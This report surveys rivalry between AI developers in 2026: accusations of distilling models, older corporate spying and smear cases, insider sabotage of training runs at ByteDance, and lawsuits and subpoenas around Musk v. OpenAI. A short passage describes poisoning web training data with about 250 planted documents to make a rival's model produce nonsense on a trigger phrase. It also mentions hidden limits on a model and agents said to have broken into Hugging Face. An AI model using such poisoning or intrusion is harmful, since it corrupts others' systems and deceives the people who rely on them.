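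OpenAI made a similar accusation the same month, telling a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its outputs, according to Just Security. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it had yet seen. On September 30 OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked its core to people associated with Moonshot. In October the technology publication The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their newest models. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately comment to Reuters, according to The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*.

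### What the accused say

IBTimes UK reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accuses American companies of trying to "kick away the ladder" that they had climbed.

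The fullest replies have come from China's government. In July its Commerce Ministry denied that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, and added that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Both statements can be true, but the ministry would have less need to argue that distillation is normal if it were sure Moonshot had not done it. In private talks that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific, according to an American official in the Reuters investigation.

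In September three American security agencies took the developers' side. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Their support carries some weight because they have sources that companies lack, but it is not fully independent confirmation, since OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed hard for the investigation (Caixin Global, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on it (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

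The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and soon switched it off for everyone, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Moonshot would have had about six weeks at most, and probably less, to collect the data and train on it. This is possible if the data went into the last stages of training, and MiniMax's alleged switch within a day shows how fast a prepared company could move. But with so little time, the agencies ought to support the claim with dates. Researchers were already complaining in July about the lack of evidence on Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

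### The joint response

Urwin (2026), in *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information on distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Anthropic also passes technical signs of a distillation campaign to cloud companies and the authorities. Google has reported a rise in distillation attempts without naming anyone.

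Sharing helps because a company that one developer blocks can turn to another. In October, Anthropic gave an early estimate that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%. Sources in the press coverage said the Chinese developers had then moved to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. Detection also has limits, since some companies buy records of conversations that other people have had with American models through legitimate accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

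Courts treat an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer far more harshly than one company's own refusal. Warning each other about fake accounts is ordinary security work, and banks do the same with fraud. If the three developers agreed not to serve certain companies, their legal position would be much weaker. There is no public evidence that they have done so.

The developers say that they are protecting the public as well as themselves. Anthropic argues that copied models probably lose the safeguards that stop people from using AI to build biological weapons, and that Chinese developers could pass such models to the military. The danger is plausible, but Anthropic did not test the safeguards of the accused companies' models in making this argument, and a careless developer could build an equally dangerous model without copying anyone. Anthropic has also long supported limits on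 selling advanced chips to China. It argued that the Chinese companies' rapid progress is no evidence against those limits, because distillation explains much of it. Both arguments may be right, but in each case Anthropic is asking the government to hold back its competitors.

### The objection that developers copied first

Many readers of Anthropic's February accusation pointed out that developers had trained their own models on other people's work without asking. In September 2025, Anthropic had agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a suit over copies it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic also faced a suit over collecting material from the discussion site Reddit (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*).

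Before that settlement, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. The same reasoning can be applied to distillation: a developer may train a model on other people's work but must obtain that work honestly. Opening thousands of accounts under false names fails that standard even if distillation itself is harmless.

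It also limits the American developers' complaint. They can object to the false accounts, but they can less easily call learning from their outputs theft while they defend learning from everyone else's work. Their best answer is that distillers build a direct substitute for the product they copy, but many writers and publishers say the same about chatbots. The distillers also paid for at least some of what they took, since the American agencies describe them buying premium subscriptions in bulk, while the authors got nothing until they sued.

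American developers also train models on rivals' outputs. The AI company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own models, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to run, so this may not have broken any rule.

xAI is a harder case for the American side. Musk's admission under oath is firmer evidence of distillation than anything American developers have published about the Chinese companies, yet the agencies' advisory concerns only Chinese ones, and it lists xAI's Grok among the victims. In December OpenAI gave Musk's company access to Astra under stricter terms. OpenAI can enforce those terms in an American court, which would be much harder against a company in Beijing, and this may explain the difference in treatment better than any difference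 in what the companies did.

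## Spying, sabotage and smear campaigns

Musk admitted that xAI trained on OpenAI's outputs when he had to answer questions under oath. Covert conduct often comes to light through a lawsuit, a leak or a witness, sometimes years later. AI developers are young companies with few such cases, so the best evidence of how rivals behave in secret comes from older parts of the technology sector.

### Spying on competitors

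In 2000 the database company Oracle was backing the American government's antitrust case against Microsoft. It hired a detective firm, Investigative Group International, to find out whether Microsoft was secretly paying groups that defended it in public. Someone working for the firm offered cleaners cash for the rubbish of one such group, the Association for Competitive Technology. The cleaners refused, and Oracle admitted hiring the detectives after the press reported the story.

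Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the investigation a "civic duty", said he had not known about particular methods and offered to send Oracle's own rubbish to Microsoft. Oracle drew some ridicule but faced no known legal penalty. Oracle's suspicion was partly correct, since Microsoft had paid for newspaper advertisements in which another group, the Independent Institute, defended Microsoft.

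The Information revealed in 2017 that Uber had tracked drivers for Lyft, its main American competitor, between 2014 and early 2016. The program, known internally as "Hell", created fake Lyft passengers who appeared to be in different parts of a city, and Lyft's app showed each one the nearest drivers. Every driver had a permanent identification number, so Uber could follow the same people over time, work out who drove for both companies and offer those drivers bonuses to stay with Uber. Only a small group, including Travis Kalanick, knew about the program. The FBI reportedly looked into it, but no charges became public.

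Lyft had also accused Uber of sabotage, saying in 2014 that 177 Uber employees had ordered and then cancelled about 5,560 Lyft rides, which wasted the drivers' time. Uber called the claim untrue and said Lyft's people had cancelled even more rides on Uber, but neither company proved its case.

Facebook's interception of Snapchat traffic is better documented, because emails show who asked for it. Snapchat encrypted its traffic, so Facebook could not see how people used the app. In June 2016 Mark Zuckerberg wrote to executives that they needed a new way to get reliable figures on Snapchat, and suggested custom software. Facebook gave the job to staff at Onavo, an Israeli company it had bought in 2013, which had a free privacy app. They wrote software for volunteers to install on their phones. It made a phone trust Facebook's servers as if they were Snapchat's, so Facebook could decrypt the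 traffic before passing it on. Facebook later did the same with YouTube and Amazon.

Pedro Canahuati, then Facebook's head of security engineering, objected in an email: "I can't think of a good argument for why this is okay." A court unsealed his email and Zuckerberg's in 2024, in a competition suit brought by advertisers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, said the emails contained nothing new and were irrelevant to the suit.

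By then Apple had made Facebook withdraw the Onavo app from the App Store, and in 2023 an Australian court had fined two Meta subsidiaries A$20 million for misleading the app's users about what happened to their data. Snapchat received none of that money.

### Rippling v. Deel

Rippling and Deel both sell payroll and staff management software. In March 2025 Rippling sued Deel, alleging that Deel had paid a Rippling employee in Dublin, Keith O'Brien, to pass it confidential information, including details of potential customers. Deel denies the allegation.

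Rippling says it caught O'Brien with a decoy, which The Monexus' *The 'Watergate of SaaS'* (2026) also describes. A Rippling lawyer wrote to three people connected with Deel and mentioned a channel on Slack, Rippling's staff messaging service, that supposedly held embarrassing material about Deel. Within hours O'Brien was searching for it. He later testified in an Irish court that he had been a paid spy for Deel and that its chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, had recruited him, according to TechCrunch's *Deel scores a lawsuit win, but not against Rippling*. The Currency reported that Rippling also asked the Irish High Court to make the bank Revolut disclose information about payments to O'Brien.

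If Rippling's account of the decoy is accurate, it is strong evidence that something in the letter reached O'Brien, because he had no other obvious reason to look for that channel. It doesn't show who told him or on whose orders. For that, Rippling relies mainly on O'Brien. Deel describes him as a whistleblower and says Rippling pressured him into telling a false story. Deel has also accused Rippling's "Competitive Intelligence Department" of running a spying campaign. Rippling denies both accusations.

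PYMNTS's *Justice Department Investigates Allegations That Deel Recruited Spy at Rival Firm Rippling* relays a Wall Street Journal report from January 2026 that the US attorney in San Francisco had sent grand jury subpoenas, which are demands for evidence in a possible criminal case. Deel said it was not aware of an investigation but would cooperate.

In February, Judge Charles Breyer let the civil suit go ahead. He said Rippling had sufficiently alleged that Deel broke trade secret law and racketeering law, which covers repeated crimes committed through an organisation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rippling to Advance Corporate Espionage Suit Against Deel* (2026). Rippling is also suing Deel's chief executive, chief operating officer and chairman personally, according to its statement *Federal Court Rejects Deel's Ploy to Evade American Justice*.

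Deel then tried to stop O'Brien from testifying because he had declined to answer more than 100 of its questions and requests, partly because he might incriminate himself. Breyer refused on September 25, 2026, noting that Deel had turned down assurances from O'Brien's lawyer that O'Brien would stop giving that reason, according to *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026). Breyer sent Deel's most serious counterclaims to private arbitration. He let Deel pursue some of its 32 claims that Rippling had misled customers, but dismissed, with permission to refile, its claim that Rippling had used the web address deal.com to divert visitors. No court has yet decided whether Deel employed a spy.

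### Hidden publicity campaigns

In 2011 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller urged American journalists to write about privacy problems in a Google feature called Social Circle. It offered to help Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher and blogger, write an article on the subject. He asked who was paying, the firm wouldn't tell him, and he published the emails. The Daily Beast then identified the client as Facebook.

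Facebook said it had never authorised or intended a smear and had only wanted independent people to confirm that Google was using information from Facebook without users' approval. Burson-Marsteller said that hiding the client broke its own rules and that it should have turned the job down. The exposure embarrassed both companies and drew less attention to Google's privacy practices than Facebook had wanted.

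Even fair criticism of Google would have deceived readers if a competitor had been behind it without saying so, because they would have taken the criticism for an independent opinion.

Facebook did something similar a few years later. The New York Times reported in November 2018 that Facebook had used Definers Public Affairs, a Washington firm run by Republican political operatives. Definers promoted criticism of Google and Apple, partly through an affiliated news site, and encouraged reporters to look into links between Facebook's critics and the financier George Soros. Soros is a frequent target of antisemitic conspiracy theories, so the effort to link him to Facebook's critics did the company far more damage than the criticism of Google and Apple.

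Facebook dropped Definers within a day. Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, said they hadn't known about the work, though Sandberg later said she had received a few emails mentioning the firm. Elliot Schrage, the departing head of communications, took responsibility for hiring Definers. Facebook denied asking the firm to spread false information.

### Open attacks between AI developers

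The leaders of AI developers openly attack each other. In January 2026, just before the World Economic Forum in Davos, OpenAI said it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it was interesting that OpenAI had done this so early and that "maybe they feel they need to make more revenue", according to Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*. The next day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company didn't need to make money from a billion free users in "some death race with some other large player".

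Both men were guessing about a competitor's finances, and their rivalry was public knowledge. Storyboard18 (2026) also reports that Hassabis said Google had no plans for advertisements in its chatbot, Gemini, a statement listeners could check later.

Anthropic went further in February with four commercials, two of them for the Super Bowl. In one, described in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026), a young man asks a muscular personal trainer how to get a six-pack. The trainer replies like a chatbot, then slips in a recommendation for insoles and a discount code. The slogan, according to Fortune (2026), was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Roche's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Criticizes Anthropic over Claude Advertising Campaign* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the campaign was meant to underline its commitment to keeping Claude free of advertising.

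Altman wrote that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI would never run advertisements like that. OpenAI had already said that its own advertisements would be clearly labelled, would appear separately from the answers and would not influence them. It had also promised to keep them out of chats about sensitive subjects such as health.

Mockery becomes deception when a speaker makes a factual claim they know is false and the audience is likely to believe it. The slogan was true, the commercials never named ChatGPT, and nobody would think that personal trainers will start speaking like chatbots. But a viewer who knew nothing of OpenAI's plans could easily have concluded that paid recommendations would soon appear inside a chatbot's advice, when the only company with a well-known plan for advertisements had promised that they would not.

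Anthropic could answer that pressure for revenue may lead a company to break a promise about advertising, which is a reasonable prediction. The commercials joked as if this were already happening, so they come close to misleading viewers without clearly doing so. A survey of what viewers believed afterwards would help show whether the commercials misled them.

Altman's reply was not entirely accurate either. He said Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", though Claude has a free version. He also complained that Anthropic blocks companies it dislikes, including OpenAI, from using its coding product. Anthropic did block OpenAI, but its stated reason was a breach of its terms.

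Unlike the Facebook campaigns, these exchanges let the public see who was speaking and discount the message. Altman could answer the commercials before the game, but Google could not answer Facebook until someone exposed its campaign.

### Sabotage inside AI companies

The most detailed account of sabotage at an AI developer concerns Tian Keyu, a Peking University student and an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. He had worked in its commercial technology team since 2021, and ByteDance dismissed him in August 2024. In November it told staff that he had attacked his team's model training in June and July by writing and altering code, because he was unhappy with how the team divided resources, according to 申妈的朋友圈 (2026), in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*.

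ByteDance sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), it is unusual for a company in China to sue an intern for so much. People inside ByteDance said the company had first left the matter to his university, and sued because he kept blaming other interns and had complained to the police about rumours.

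The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both the claim for 8 million and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). He also lost his internship wages, according to the same article. Tian says the 500,000 yuan was equal to those wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so it may already include the lost wages. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

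Tian admits interfering with a colleague's work, but on a much smaller scale than ByteDance describes. In a podcast that month, he said that another intern had been taking computing power from quieter colleagues and stopping their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had changed nothing. He had GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, write a program to freeze or stop that intern's jobs, and used it about five times in ten days. He called this "simple justice", conceded that it was immature and apologised to the company, but he rejects the word "poisoning", as 杨 (2026) reports in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒*.

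Less than 13 hours later, former colleagues published a long account contradicting his. 虎嗅's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026) says that five of them signed it. They allege that the interference lasted from March to July 30 and that Tian altered PyTorch, the software that ran the training, so that the damage looked like random faults. They describe noise mixed into a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and code that changed a run's random settings.

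According to 虎嗅's *双面田柯宇* (2026), the first project affected, LlamaGen, used fewer than 100 processors, so there was little computing power to compete for at that stage. The later faults left processors running uselessly, which freed none for anyone else. If the colleagues are right about this, Tian's explanation fits the facts poorly. But 虎嗅 cautions that the colleagues' report is one side's account, and Tian had not responded to its technical details by mid-October.

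ByteDance's account falls between the two, and the company had reasons both to overstate and to understate the interference. Its lawyers wanted large damages, so they would presumably have alleged five months of interference if they could prove it. But ByteDance also wanted to reassure customers. According to TechNode, it insisted that the affected work was a research project with no effect on its business, and that reports of 8,000 processors and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated. The colleagues describe one of the targets, a video model called Goku, as a project in which ByteDance was investing heavily.

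Tian's motive is also unclear. 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元* and am730's *字節跳動實習生涉「模型投毒」被炒 創業估值兩億美元* relay the same Bloomberg interview, but the first says that he wanted to free computing power for other researchers, and the second says that he wanted it for himself because he thought his own project was more valuable. On the podcast, he said he had never been short of computing power.

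A Beijing court treated a different engineer far more severely. The man, named only as Wang, worked on AI-made short dramas at a technology company. In September 2024 he used an old password to log in to servers his department had given up, and entered a command to delete another department's files. The command ran for 17 hours and wiped 89 terabytes, including training data and models for AI games, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026).

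Wang said he had thought the data was useless. Prosecutors found that he had promised an acquaintance some of the company's computing power and wanted to make room for the man's model. He later wrote to the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay about 204,000 yuan. An appeal court upheld the judgment. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) calls this Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The court found serious harm to AI development, but the motive was a favour to an outsider, not rivalry with the games team.

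### Sabotage between developers

No public court finding or admission shows that one leading AI developer deliberately damaged another's models or computer systems. The ByteDance and Beijing cases both involve people harming their own employer. xAI's dismissed suit against OpenAI was about the alleged theft of trade secrets (Law360, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*). No company decided that OpenAI's agents should break into Hugging Face.

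The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 that Andrew Ng described probably come closest to an exception, since some of the researchers who got weakened answers presumably worked for competitors. But whatever its motive, Anthropic weakened its own product without touching anyone else's computers, and nobody has shown that a leading rival lost work because of the limits.

A company could also sabotage a rival from outside by planting misleading text on web pages that the rival collects as training data. In a 2025 experiment, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models of several sizes produce nonsense whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The largest of those models was far smaller than leading commercial models, and making a model produce nonsense on cue is easier than making it generally worse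 without anyone noticing.

### Why sabotage is hard to detect

Large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a fault that appears on only a few of many processors may come from the hardware, the data, the settings or the code. Goku's developers therefore spent months rereading logs and repeating runs on different machines. They found the altered code by chance on July 30, when someone looking into a failure noticed odd changes on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. According to the colleagues, Tian had been attending their meetings to find the cause.

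That team had its own logs and a suspect in the same office. A developer attacked by a rival would also have to link the saboteur to the company that benefits, which usually takes messages, payment records or a witness. The developer might then keep quiet, because announcing that someone had corrupted its model would frighten customers and investors.

The older cases show how long secrets of this kind can last:

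| Conduct | How it came out | Time from start to exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle's detectives | Cleaners refused the money | About a year at most |
| Facebook's campaign against Google | A blogger published the emails | Weeks |
| Uber's tracking of Lyft drivers | A press report on the program | About three years |
| Facebook's interception of Snapchat traffic | A court unsealed emails in another dispute | Eight years for the main emails |
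| Facebook's use of Definers | A newspaper investigation | About a year |
| Deel's alleged spy | A decoy message | Some months |

Of these victims, only Rippling, in the last case, exposed the conduct through its own efforts, and it already had a suspicion to test. The list includes only conduct that somebody exposed, so the true delays are probably longer, and some campaigns may never come out.

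How much the lack of public evidence should reduce suspicion of sabotage depends on how likely such acts are to become public. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone initially sees a 20% chance that one leading developer has sabotaged another in recent years. If such an act had an 80% chance of becoming public by now, the lack of evidence should lower that estimate to about 5%. If it had only a 30% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 15%, which comes nowhere near clearing the developers.

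Some features of the AI industry make misconduct more likely to be exposed than it was at Uber or Facebook. Researchers often change employers, several developers are suing each other, and lawyers in those suits can demand internal emails. These factors should expose a large operation that many employees knew about, especially one that began a few years ago. They are much less likely to expose one engineer quietly spoiling a rival's data this autumn.

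## Lawsuits and subpoenas against rivals and critics

A company can sue a rival openly, whereas it would have to hide corrupting the rival's training run. The lawsuit can do a good deal of harm even if the company loses.

### How a case hurts the side that wins

In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers whatever the result. After OpenAI defeated xAI's trade secrets suit, it asked for just over $1 million in legal fees and got nothing. OpenAI could easily afford to pay its own lawyers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group with one employee, took in less than $75,000 in a year, about as much as OpenAI's revenue per minute in the third quarter of 2026.

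Suppose a critic is sued for $10 million. The claim has only a 5% chance of success, but defending against it costs $1 million. The critic's expected loss is $1.5 million, two thirds of it in legal costs. If leaving one chapter out of a report would have prevented the suit, the next critic may well leave out a similar chapter, even though they would almost certainly win in court.

A lawsuit can also threaten a company's funding. OpenAI (2025) says in its counterclaims against Elon Musk that some investors had insisted on the right to take their money back with interest if it did not simplify its corporate structure. Anyone who could delay that change in court could therefore put that money at risk.

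Each side in a lawsuit can also demand the other's emails, notes and sworn testimony, and material disclosed in one case can be used in another. The journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came to light in Musk's suit. In March 2026 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give the journal to the plaintiffs suing it there over copyright, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). Two months later she ordered OpenAI to hand over testimony that Brockman, Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had given in Musk's case, according to MLex (2026).

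A lawsuit or subpoena may also frighten people close to the target. Donors, suppliers and former employees who spoke in confidence don't want their names in a rival's files, and campaigners who can't promise to protect their sources will hear less from them.

### What the law does about abusive suits

The US Constitution protects the right to go to court as part of the right to petition the government. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, a company does not break antitrust law by suing a competitor, even if it hopes the suit will hurt that competitor.

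The exception is sham litigation. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Supreme Court set a two-part test. The suit must first be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win it. If it is, the court then asks whether the company wanted to hurt its competitor through the legal process itself rather than through the result. Columbia had sued a hotel for renting films to its guests, and lost. The hotel called the suit a sham, but the Court disagreed because Columbia had good grounds for thinking it might win.

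A company with a plausible claim may therefore sue out of pure spite. For a series of suits, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, instead asks whether the company files them as a policy, without regard to their merits. Such a policy is also hard to prove. In 1994 the court found no sham in a series of 29 suits, because 15 of them had succeeded. A victim who proves a sham must still prove the rest of an antitrust case, which usually means showing that the other company has monopoly power or is close to it.

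Many states also have laws against suits that punish speech, called anti-SLAPP laws after "strategic lawsuits against public participation". In California, the defendant in a suit over speech on a public issue can ask the judge to strike the claim early. The plaintiff must then show that it will probably win, and pays the defendant's legal costs if it can't. If the critic in the example above could recover those costs by winning, their expected loss would fall from $1.5 million to about $550,000.

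California's anti-SLAPP law applies to legal claims, so someone who is subpoenaed but isn't a party to the suit generally can't use it. The law excludes most of what companies say about competitors' products to promote their own, so it helps critics more than rivals. In federal court it covers only claims under state law. According to Mealey's *9th Circuit Tosses Appeal As Lacking Jurisdiction In Anti-SLAPP Online Review Row* (2025), the Ninth Circuit decided in October 2025 that a defendant who loses a motion under the law can't appeal immediately. The defendant must therefore pay for the rest of the case before appealing.

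People who receive subpoenas have to rely on the ordinary rules for gathering evidence, which few of them know until they find a lawyer. The material requested must be relevant to a claim or defence in the case, and the sender must take reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden. A recipient can object in writing, usually within two weeks, and the sender must then ask a judge to enforce the demand. The judge can make the sender pay some of the cost of complying.

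### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He left its board in 2018 and set up xAI in March 2023. A year later he sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging the company had broken a "Founding Agreement" to stay a non-profit when it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-4, according to JAM Broadcasting's *What to know about the Elon Musk v Sam Altman trial*.

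Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and OpenAI says he gave no reason. Two months later he filed a federal suit, which grew to include xAI as a plaintiff and Microsoft as a defendant. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of fraud, racketeering and antitrust violations, among other things. They allege that OpenAI made investors promise not to fund competitors such as xAI, which would be another way of raising rivals' costs. OpenAI denies this allegation.

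In its counterclaims, OpenAI describes the suits as part of a harassment campaign. It alleges that Musk backed a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 just after quietly founding xAI. Weeks later, his lawyer allegedly demanded confidential records from OpenAI, presenting Musk as a concerned former donor without mentioning xAI. OpenAI also says Musk privately urged investors to stay out of Stargate, its data centre venture. Musk and xAI denied the main allegations in August 2026, according to a Chinese-language analysis on Mondaq.

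OpenAI's two formal claims against Musk, for unfair competition and for interfering with its business relationships, both concern a takeover offer. On February 10, 2025, while a judge was considering Musk's request to halt OpenAI's restructuring, his lawyer offered OpenAI's board $97.375 billion for the non-profit's assets on behalf of xAI and other investors. The board unanimously rejected the offer within days.

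OpenAI calls the offer a sham. It says the letter contained no evidence of financing, none of the bidders had examined the business, and the price was a joke about a character named 974 Praf in a science fiction novel. According to OpenAI, one backer, Ron Baron, said on television that he had committed $5 million, about 0.005% of the price, and suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. OpenAI may have built its claims around the bid because the doctrine that protects lawsuits doesn't protect takeover offers.

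Musk's bid could have done some good, whatever his motive. OpenAI's non-profit was going to exchange its interest in the business for shares in a new company, and a high outside offer would have made it harder to give the charity too little. Musk's lawyers soon said that he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. A genuine buyer would be unlikely to say that, but someone trying to protect the charity or to stop a competitor from raising money might.

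In March 2025 the judge refused to halt the restructuring, and OpenAI completed it that October. The suit and the bid may have made fundraising harder, but OpenAI still raised money in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion.

Musk dropped his fraud claims against OpenAI and Altman shortly before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had postponed the antitrust claims. That left two claims, that OpenAI had breached its duties as a charity and that it had unjustly enriched itself.

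Testimony lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory because judges decide such claims, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She was already hearing testimony on damages, and a witness who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations had been testifying for an hour when the clerk interrupted with the verdict, as Schrager describes.

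OpenAI argued that Musk stopped donating directly in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. It says he knew about the plan in advance and turned down a stake. The cut-off dates for his claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jury found that any harm had occurred earlier.

The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. It also never considered OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival AI business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

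**After the verdict.** Musk said he would appeal. A party normally has to wait until the whole case is over, so the next day he asked the judge for an early final judgment on the two claims. As of August 2026 she had not granted one and he had not filed an appeal. (The appeal that xAI announced in July concerns its trade secrets suit.)

The antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims are still pending. In June Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubt about the antitrust claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments instead of dismissing the claims. In July she appointed a mediator to try to settle everything at once.

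TIME (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury it was "too late now to gin up something to harm a competitor". After the verdict, he called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk says that Altman and Brockman stole a charity, and that the only question was "WHEN they did it".

Musk's past makes his account harder to believe. OpenAI says that in 2017 he wanted a for-profit company himself, with a majority stake and "initial control", and that he later proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. He also sued only after OpenAI was successful and he had a competing company. But donors often ignore a charity's affairs until large sums are involved, and his own ambitions don't show whether OpenAI kept its promises.

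The judge's rulings support Musk on this point. Before the verdict, she twice refused to decide the timing question herself because the facts were in dispute. A claim that deserves a jury is hard to call baseless, so these two claims would almost certainly not count as a sham, even if Musk mainly hoped to hurt OpenAI. The emergency request and the bid fit OpenAI's reading better, because both would have interfered with its business before anyone had decided whether he was right.

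### OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits

To defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI demanded documents from people and companies outside the case. These included Meta, because Musk had tried to bring Mark Zuckerberg into his bid for OpenAI. Meta replied that it had not joined the bid and that OpenAI should ask the companies that had, according to Fortune (2025). In late August 2025, a magistrate judge sided with Meta, ruling that questions about the bid and any role Meta had in it would have to wait (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

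OpenAI also subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised its restructuring. According to Particle News, six of them had no part in OpenAI's lawsuit with Musk. The seventh, a small policy group called Encode, had only filed a brief in the case, and denied any contact with Musk. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) gives the fullest account of the demands.

The Midas Project had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI and organised an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures. OpenAI wanted to know who had funded the group, when and how much, and demanded every document the group had about OpenAI's governance and structure. It also asked for the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder. Some of those employees had spoken in confidence. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said he would gladly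 have answered a question about funding from Musk.

In early August, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, with two subpoenas at his home, one for Encode and one for him personally. OpenAI asked for documents about Musk's involvement in founding Encode, which had some bearing on the case, but it also asked for everything Encode had on SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode had worked on, and its "potential impact on OpenAI". Another non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly had to answer similar questions about an earlier safety bill and about one that might have blocked OpenAI's restructuring.

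Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Musk was trying to damage OpenAI for his own benefit, that Encode had opposed the restructuring in Musk's lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Kwon also said that using a sheriff to serve a subpoena was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 but had suggested ways to align it with other standards. According to The Decoder, Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked who was "really funding" the groups and whether their backers owned shares in competitors.

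It was fair to ask whether Musk funded the groups, because OpenAI accuses him of running a campaign against it, and secret payments to its critics would be evidence of that. A connection was plausible for the Future of Life Institute, one of the seven, since Musk gave it $10 million in 2015. O'Leary's complaint that the groups dodged the question is harder to accept for all of them. The San Francisco Foundation says it met OpenAI's representatives months before the subpoena and told them it had no relationship with Musk.

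No judge appears to have ruled on the non-profits' subpoenas individually. But in August, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's bid said the court was reconsidering after seeing the "scope of the discovery" OpenAI was seeking as a result. The Future of Life Institute received a subpoena on October 2, about five weeks after the magistrate judge had told OpenAI to wait. That ruling covered only the bid, so the subpoena did not necessarily violate it. The institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre described the subpoena's demands as "quite broad".

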